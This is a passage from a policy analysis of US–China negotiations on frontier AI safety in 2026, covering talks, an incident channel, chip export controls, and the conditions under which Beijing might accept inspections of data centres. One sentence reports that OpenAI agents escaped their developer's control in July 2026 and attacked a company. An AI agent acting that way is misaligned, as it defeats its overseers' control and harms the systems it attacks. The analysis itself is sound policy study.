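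The two governments also describe their broader relationship in different terms. In May, the Americans said it should rest on "fairness and reciprocity", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The Chinese list of September adds "respect" and puts it first. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, explained all three terms in the Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, part of a Chinese-sponsored supplement. In his account, respect covers each country's sovereignty, social system and path of development. Fairness rules out seeking "unilateral absolute advantage". Reciprocity means that the two countries are equal in sovereignty and that "neither side stands above the other".

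Mutual inspections could satisfy Wang's definition of reciprocity if Chinese inspectors could enter American data centres on the same terms. His definition of fairness is harder to reconcile with American policy, which openly aims to keep the United States ahead.

### Shenzhen and the missing November meeting

On 10 November Bessent gave the most specific account so far of what the dialogue might involve. He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The reported remarks do not mention compute or verification.

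Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later announced a firmer result, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

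This understanding goes well beyond nuclear weapons, but Bessent is the main source for it. The Chinese accounts mention human control of AI and closer cooperation, but not the rule about military operations. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. They would first have to decide which operations are "major" and how much a person must do, including whether an officer who approves a list of targets in three seconds counts as involved.

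Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to the Epoch Times report *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). He gave no details. He also said he would oppose rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

The dialogue promised for November was separate from the Shenzhen summit. Both governments had confirmed it for 27 November but were still settling the agenda and the participants, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin published an article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), who argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The magazine still described the meeting as due that month, so the summit had evidently not replaced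 it. By early December neither government appeared to have published an account of the meeting, so it is unknown whether it took place, who attended, or whether they discussed testing, compute or verification.

### Where the agreements stand on the six steps

The table places each result on the six steps of oversight.

| Result | Nearest step | What the other government can check |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Voluntary reporting, at most | Nothing |
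| Pledge on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | None, since it is a promise without oversight | Nothing |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Voluntary reporting | Nothing beyond what the speakers choose to explain |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Incident notification | Perhaps the effects of an incident on its own computers |
| Exchange of testing methods, expected by Bessent | Voluntary reporting, and a possible start for shared testing | The methods, but not the models |
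| Understanding on military AI, November 2026 | None, since it is a promise without oversight | Nothing |

The incident channel is the most demanding of these, but Berkowitz notes that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments could have disagreed, for example, about the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The agents attacked an American company, so Washington might have called it a domestic matter, while Beijing might have wanted a warning in case the agents attacked Chinese computers next.

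Governments have written clearer rules for nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, they agreed on a convention that requires a state to report an accident if the radiation could affect safety in another country. The state must give details including the time, place and probable cause. China and the United States have both joined the convention. A similar AI agreement could require a warning whenever an agent operates outside its developer's control and reaches computers abroad.

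A channel also helps only if both sides answer it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two militaries now plan a memorandum on crisis communication, according to the Xinhua list. The memorandum might make such refusals less likely, though the list does not connect it with AI.

Exchanging test methods is less demanding than the channel but could do more for verification. If American and Chinese testers agreed on how to measure whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, they could understand each other's results and later run the same test on the same model. Neither government would need to hand over weights at the start.

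### What Beijing could gain from a deal between two countries

An agreement with Washington would give China access to American laboratories, which it cannot get from the UN or WAICO. It would also keep the findings between the two governments, whereas a multilateral inspectorate might employ staff from Japan or India and report to a board that included China's rivals. With only two parties, each could respond directly to a breach by stopping the other's visits.

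The Cold War offers a precedent. A 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles allowed up to 30 American inspectors to live beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and the same number of Soviet inspectors to live beside an American one in Utah. Neither side depended on an international agency. Such symmetry would fit Wang's definition of reciprocity well.

China could also ask for relief from export controls. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that Beijing needed to stop a "spiral" of new American controls. If Washington offered to relax some of them in exchange for inspections, Chinese officials could present the deal as a fair trade. China can also use its exports of critical minerals to bargain.

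### Chips and third countries

The same chip dispute could make an agreement unattractive to Beijing. The restrictions that Washington announced on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, also limit Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in other countries. An inspector who learned which chips a Chinese developer lacked could help American officials design the next restrictions.

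The same limit on training would affect the two countries differently. If it constrained American developers but not Chinese ones, China could catch up, so Washington would probably refuse. A freeze at each country's current level would preserve the American lead. Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in chips. He has an interest in saying so, but Chinese negotiators would still have to consider whether a freeze would make a temporary disadvantage permanent.

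A treaty between the two countries would also miss some of the computing used to train Chinese models. Chinese companies have trained models on American chips in rented data centres in South-East Asia, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press report. Inspectors would need Malaysia's consent to enter a data centre there, even if Washington and Beijing had agreed to the inspection, and a Chinese government that champions sovereignty could hardly dispute that. The November restrictions may reduce this kind of training, but chips from other suppliers could replace the American ones.

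China's claim to speak for developing countries also gives it a reason to keep the talks limited. On 28 September a journalist asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether the dialogue with Washington was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo said China wanted to continue the exchanges but supported the UN as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The two governments can exchange warnings without offending other countries. If they also agreed on who may use powerful AI, as Bessent suggested in May, other countries could reasonably accuse China of joining the kind of small circle it condemns.

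Beijing could reduce this problem by negotiating with Washington first and then opening the agreement to others, much as the United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together in the 1960s before bringing it to the UN. But many developing countries still resent that treaty's unequal duties, and Beijing would not want to be blamed for repeating them.

### Calls to slow down

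In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow frontier development, and some employees of American developers have given similar warnings. Chinese officials do not seem to have responded directly. Guo, Wang and Xi neither supported nor rejected a slowdown in their reported remarks that autumn, and Xi's statement about human control is compatible with either position.

Beijing had little reason to reply. The proposal came from a company, and China's foreign ministry insists that companies must not take over the work of states. The American government was not offering to slow down. Bessent said after Shenzhen that "we must stay ahead", and Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd. China would benefit if American companies slowed down on their own, without promising anything in return. But if they asked China to slow down too, China would need a way to confirm that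 they had done so.

Chinese officials have been much more vocal about a slowdown that Washington imposes. The November restrictions have reportedly delayed some Chinese models, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. The headline quotes Guo, who was speaking about export controls in general. Alibaba's chief executive said the company was training its next main model on its own chips. A Chinese official could easily suspect that an American call for restraint had the same purpose as the restrictions, even if the call was sincere.

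### What can Washington offer in return?

The United States told the Security Council in September that it rejected any global scheme to control AI. That position weakens any American request to inspect Chinese laboratories, because Beijing can ask why they should admit outsiders when American laboratories will not.

The refusal does not rule out a bilateral agreement, because the administration objects to an international authority above the state and a treaty with China need not create one. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods shows that the administration will discuss safety with Beijing when it controls the terms. But admitting Chinese inspectors would be a much bigger step than comparing methods, and many members of Congress would regard the inspectors as spies.

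A treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. Congress would probably also have to pass a law giving inspectors access to private companies, as it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998. The 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. If Congress wrote the same exception into an AI law, China would almost certainly claim one too, and each government could then keep inspectors out of the laboratories that worried the other most.

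Beijing might find its own companies easier to open to inspection, since its regulators can already inspect many of them. But relations were worsening again by December, when the US government warned American companies about the risks of doing business in China, including penalties for complying with American sanctions. China's Commerce Ministry called the warning "a malicious interference in China's internal affairs", according to WPXI, although Washington was only advising its own companies. Trump and Xi were due to meet again later that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

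## Under what conditions might Beijing accept verification, and where do analysts put its limits?

Chinese officials do not appear to have said publicly which checks on frontier AI they would accept. Analysts infer China's limits from its official texts, record with inspectors and behaviour in talks, and they disagree widely. Technical research does not settle the matter. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop verification before technical ones do, but they do not work out how the United States and China would confirm that each was enforcing the rules at home.

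### Four readings of Beijing's position

Some analysts think China's attachment to sovereignty leaves little room for intrusive checks. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia called AI a "core sovereignty capability" and said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) finds that the global framework Beijing promotes puts sovereignty and state control first. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, see similar priorities in China's 2025 domestic AI safety framework, which names national sovereignty as a key principle and treats non-interference in a country's political system as part of trustworthy AI. They think Beijing has so far considered model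 safety mainly in terms of the regime's own security.

Much of this evidence concerns model outputs and who sets the rules, rather than inspection. Inspectors counting chips would not learn whether a Chinese model refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, as Wong and Fedasiuk say DeepSeek's models do. Su was talking about a plan from American firms, which differs from a treaty that China had helped to write. Observers can also easily overstate the role of sovereignty in Chinese statements. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, described China as promoting "AI sovereignty" at the Shanghai conference in July, although Xi did not use the word "sovereignty" in his speech there.

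A second group thinks China's position is negotiable. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, puts reciprocity first among her principles for cooperation with Washington. She says China would not accept compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US", according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter from Concordia AI. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, also thinks Beijing could change its position, but only under pressure. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Chinese leaders fear falling further behind more than they fear misuse of AI by criminals or terrorists, and will therefore refuse real limits as long as they hope to catch up. He expects they would want an agreement that also limited the United States if the American lead grew large enough to frighten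 them.

The bargaining view is weakened by the lack of any known case of China offering inspections in exchange for something else. Cai's list of things to exchange includes incident reports, testing methods and ways to detect deepfakes, but no visits. Before the May 2026 summit, China had also said that it would not discuss the growth of its nuclear arsenal, according to Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026). McGuire adds that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. If Beijing expects equal terms to make its weakness permanent, they would not persuade it to accept inspections.

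More hostile analysts think China wants oversight mainly to restrain American companies. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, claims that Beijing favours international AI arms control because it intends to cheat and gain an advantage. Others point to Chinese requests for access. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that a Chinese think tank asked to use Anthropic's Mythos model and Amodei refused. Chinese researchers also argue that nobody can assess a model's safety properly without access to it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that officials in Washington can easily hear this as a request for American technology.

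These requests also have a defensive explanation. Mythos can find unknown weaknesses in software, and a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* thinks China's leaders are probably deeply worried that someone could use such a model against their country. The charge that Beijing intends to cheat is a claim about its motives, and verification exists for rivals who suspect each other of cheating. China also could not get oversight of only American companies, because Washington would demand the same access in return.

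The last reading is that China's political system could not host an independent inspector. No Chinese regulator is independent of the Communist Party. For example, the head of the Cyberspace Administration is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society. Local officials are also a problem because they often want to protect companies that bring growth and prestige. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, some officials under-reported emissions until the central government sent its own inspection teams.

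However, a joint team with foreign members would not need the Chinese regulator to be independent, and strong state control could even help the team gain access to developers. A post on the online forum LessWrong, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, points out that Chinese regulators already make companies test their models against a list of 31 censorship risks. Regulators could also make them test whether a model helps people build biological weapons. Wong and Fedasiuk describe an existing standard for training data, under which developers sample 4,000 items from each source and reject the source if more than 5 per cent are "illegal and negative". The Chinese state might still not report honestly to foreigners, which is the main reason for having foreigners on the team.

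China's record with inspectors best fits the bargaining view, if that view also counts what China would lose by refusing inspections. Claims about China's secret intentions are much harder to test.

### What would Beijing want first?

The arguments of these analysts, and of Chinese scholars, suggest seven conditions for Chinese consent. Beijing has not issued such a list.

- The United States accepts the same duties.
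- Washington relaxes its chip controls, or keeps them separate from the inspections.
- The inspections have a mandate from the UN or from a treaty between the two governments.
- Inspectors cannot take model weights or enter military sites.
- A Chinese agency carries out the first checks.
- The rules cover only the largest training runs.
- Both governments believe that the danger is real.

The condition for verification with the most official support in China is that both sides accept equal duties. Foreign Minister Wang Yi's definition of reciprocity and the Data Security Law both support it, although China has accepted one-way end-use visits. An agreement on frontier AI would probably have to bind both sides equally, because China gains little from one-way inspections unless Washington offers something else in return.

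### Chip controls

Recent proposals show why chip controls matter. Amodei's September essay called for both a global slowdown that included China and continued restrictions on chip sales to China. When a journalist asked about the essay, Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Guo did not say whether China would accept a slowdown. The state-run Global Times was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook". China Daily, another state newspaper, complained that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. This objection to exclusion leaves room for a framework that China had joined.

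MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the safety talks. They would also bar American officials from using the talks to hold back Chinese models. McGuire agrees that the talks should not cover chips, but he wants Washington to tighten the controls at the same time. He estimates that China will produce about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, and that closing loopholes in the controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He thinks relaxing the controls in return for a promise would be a gamble on China's goodwill.

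The evidence does not clearly favour either side. Beijing agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel in September while the controls were in force, so it does not need relief to talk. Washington tightened the controls on 16 November, and three days later Xi again asked for closer coordination on AI safety. The new restrictions evidently did not end his interest, but he had made similar requests before them, so his latest request does not show that pressure works. Full relief is unlikely in any case. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

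Separation is more realistic, but it would have to cover the inspectors' findings as well as the agenda, so that American officials could not use those findings to design new restrictions.

### Who gives the mandate, and who checks first?

Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) finds that US and Chinese policy statements conflict over the role of bodies like the UN in overseeing AI. Chinese officials call the UN the main channel for AI governance, and Cai warns against a closed club of a few technological powers. But Beijing did not accept the report on Xinjiang despite its UN backing, and a bilateral treaty would have other advantages for Beijing.

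An agreement between China and the United States could also take in other countries later. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests extending the pledge on human control of nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, then taking it to the UN, according to Concordia AI's newsletter. A new agency would take longer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed its standard inspection terms only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding.

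The case for having a Chinese agency go first rests on precedent, since one acted as an intermediary between the inspectors and the site in most earlier arrangements. No agency is an obvious choice for AI, because Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and other technical bodies can test models but cannot give orders to ministries, while the Cyberspace Administration has authority over content and data but does not specialise in frontier risks. The foreign ministry, which would probably sign a treaty, lacks the necessary technical staff and does not have the rank to direct the technical bodies or the Cyberspace Administration.

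The latest Chinese safety framework asks developers to validate safety during training, Poe Zhao told The Indian Express, but it is only guidance. Beijing would have to turn some of that guidance into law before any agency could enforce it. Even then, Washington would not rely on a Chinese agency's findings alone, so foreign inspectors would have to repeat some of the agency's checks.

### Secrets and size

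Given China's secrecy and data laws, Beijing would almost certainly require some protection for secrets, though no official text discusses model weights in an inspection. Mark Daley, an AI researcher at Western University in Canada, explains in *Proving the Negative* (2026) why such protection is hard to provide. He draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance also reveals weaknesses. A monitor checking whether a training run stayed below a limit might also learn how quickly a country could gather its chips and which buildings did work for the army.

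Better technology does not remove the problem. Daley points out that even summary records could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and that a rival could store them and analyse them years later with stronger AI. He expects a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, the restrictions leave doubts, opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access, and the fear of spying grows. He proposes equipment that would let the inspected side confirm what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, but admits that nobody has shown this can work against a hostile state.

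*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends that governments keep AI data centres away from military sites, which makes those sites easier to protect. China would still have to decide how to handle military computing in ordinary data centres.

Limiting the rules to the largest training runs has support in both countries. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow areas where the two sides clearly share a risk. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes limiting inspections to the largest chip clusters. Beijing would also have a self-interested reason to favor a high threshold, since American companies have more chips and would probably have more runs above it.

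However, a fixed limit would soon become outdated. Daley notes that more efficient training could produce a dangerous model below the limit, and that a model can gain abilities after training if it uses more computing power to reason through each answer. Washington might therefore ask to lower the limit regularly, and each reduction would bring more Chinese sites under inspection.

### Do both governments fear the same thing?

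Chinese leaders take some AI risks seriously. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). In May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, the think tank attached to Chen's ministry, published an essay warning that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. The monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety also rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a column in the Jewish World Review.

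But Beijing sees some of the danger as coming from the United States. Chen warned of AI in the hands of hostile forces and accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hinder other countries' innovation, according to The Korea Times. A minister with these worries may want stronger Chinese models more than inspectors. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". AI Frontiers judged in 2025 that China ranked frontier safety below development and economic growth.

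McGuire doubts that warnings alone will change this. He notes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantial on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, then signed agreements on a hotline and a limited test ban within nine months. China never went through such a crisis with a rival. By the same logic, a serious AI accident might do more for verification than years of dialogue, although he thinks it would be irresponsible to wait for one.

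The table shows how strong the basis for each condition is and what would indicate that the governments had met it.

| Condition | Basis | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal duties | Official statements on reciprocity | Congress passes a law admitting inspectors to American data centres on the same terms |
| Chip controls relaxed or kept separate | Officials oppose the controls; the link to inspections is inference | A treaty bars the use of inspection findings in export decisions, and both governments keep to it |
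| UN or bilateral mandate | Official support for the UN; acceptance of a bilateral treaty is inference | Both governments sign a text that names the inspecting body |
| Protection of weights and military sites | Secrecy and data laws; the application to weights is inference | Engineers from both countries try to extract secrets through the monitoring equipment and fail |
| First checks by a Chinese agency | Inference from earlier inspections | Beijing gives one agency the power to enter AI laboratories and the staff to test models |
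| Largest runs only | Chinese scholars' proposals | The two sides agree on a number and a date for revising it |
| Shared belief in the danger | Official warnings; their weight against other goals is inference | Beijing holds back an important Chinese model because it failed a safety test |

Some analysts would begin without these conditions. Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, with each country protecting itself for its own reasons and telling the other what it is doing. MacCarthy and Schonander support this approach and would rule out trading concessions. The approach requires very little of Beijing, but for the same reason it would not show whether either government was telling the truth.

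### A hypothetical agreement

Suppose the United States and China sign an agreement with three terms. Each government declares every data centre on its territory that can draw more than 100 megawatts. A joint team visits a random sample of these centres each year and checks the chips against the declaration. Model weights stay on site.

At the efficiency assumed for the 200-megawatt training run described earlier, a 100-megawatt data centre would hold about 72,500 chips. It could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, roughly 75 times the computation DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. A developer could avoid the agreement by building at 95 megawatts, or by splitting a larger run between two such sites.

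Suppose also that China declares 40 data centres, that two of the entries are false, and that the team visits eight sites a year.

chance of missing both = (32 ÷ 40) × (31 ÷ 39) ≈ 0.64

The team would therefore have a 36 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the two in the first year. Over three years, with a new sample each year, the chance would rise to about 74 per cent. Sixteen visits a year would raise the first-year figure to 65 per cent. These figures assume that the inspectors recognise a false entry and that nobody moves the chips first. The sample would leave out any site that China had not declared.

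The number of visits would be a political choice. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

The next table compares the agreement, and some additions that Washington might want, with China's known positions.

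| Term | China's position | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring civilian data centres | Permitted, if officials approve the release of the data | Official: Data Security Law |
| Declaring military data centres | Silent, but refusal is likely | Inference from secrecy rules |
| Visits by a joint team under a treaty | Silent on AI | Inference: China has accepted foreign inspectors in other fields |
| Visits under American law without China's consent | Forbidden | Official: statements against "long-arm jurisdiction" |
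| Random choice of sites | Silent | Inference: China has usually kept some control over what inspectors see |
| Weights that stay on site | Nothing forbids it | Inference from data laws and draft export controls |
| Use of findings for sanctions | Opposed | Official: statements against unilateral sanctions |
| Tests of a model's political answers | Probably opposed | Inference from the principle of non-interference |

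None of the three main terms conflicts with a known Chinese position if the agreement leaves out military sites. Officials have not said whether they would accept the visits. The strongest objections are to what Washington might do outside the agreement, either by acting without consent or by using the results against Chinese companies.

Specific treaty provisions could still lead Beijing to reject verification. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lets the United States and China each run its own verification effort, building on its intelligence services, and gives both the inspection results. Beijing would have the same rights as Washington, but it has long distrusted evidence from a rival's spies. The draft also provides protection and asylum for whistleblowers. Chinese officials would very probably regard an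 American offer of asylum to a DeepSeek engineer as interference, even if the treaty allowed it.

Chip counts would also leave the training itself unchecked. Daley's own example goes further by having developers declare every training run above a set amount of computing before it begins. Their equipment would produce records that nobody could secretly change. A secretariat governed by both countries would compare these records with the chip inventories and ask for managed access if something looked wrong. This would give much better warning of a dangerous model, since a visit after the run comes too late. It would also reveal far more about Chinese laboratories, so Beijing might agree to declare buildings years before it agreed to declare runs.

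Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and how to respond to one, such as with stricter inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets. Because China would have agreed to these penalties, they would not be the unilateral kind it opposes.

### Is Washington harder to persuade?

Daley's argument suggests that the leading country may be harder to persuade to accept monitoring. Both rivals gain from early warning if neither expects a short lead to last. But if a large lead would bring a permanent advantage, the country behind would welcome monitoring and the leader would have no reason to join. Daley does not say which government he has in mind, but McGuire estimates that the United States is eight months ahead.

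American statements support this view. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a United States that seeks "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September he had called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy".

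American institutions are not ready for inspections either. Asia Society finds that no US agency has both the skill to test models and authority over their release, and that developers submit models for testing voluntarily. The White House forced out the new head of the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

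Some American analysts oppose signing any agreement. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that a partner could leave a treaty and build freely while the others held back, or stay in and cheat. For the first danger, it cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of Japan and four other powers. Both dangers are greatest when a treaty limits what countries may build. If an agreement required only declarations, the United States could continue its own development and would lose less if China broke its word.

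*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that an inspection agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China, and that access to chips could encourage countries to join. Such an agency might be easier to create, but it would have no inspectors in China, the only country besides the United States with developers near the frontier.

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo. McGuire doubts that China would keep an agreement, but accepts that a future one could place modest limits on American AI. He would widen the American lead first, to give Beijing more reason to sign. If Daley is right about leaders, however, a wider lead would also give Washington less reason to let anyone inspect American laboratories.
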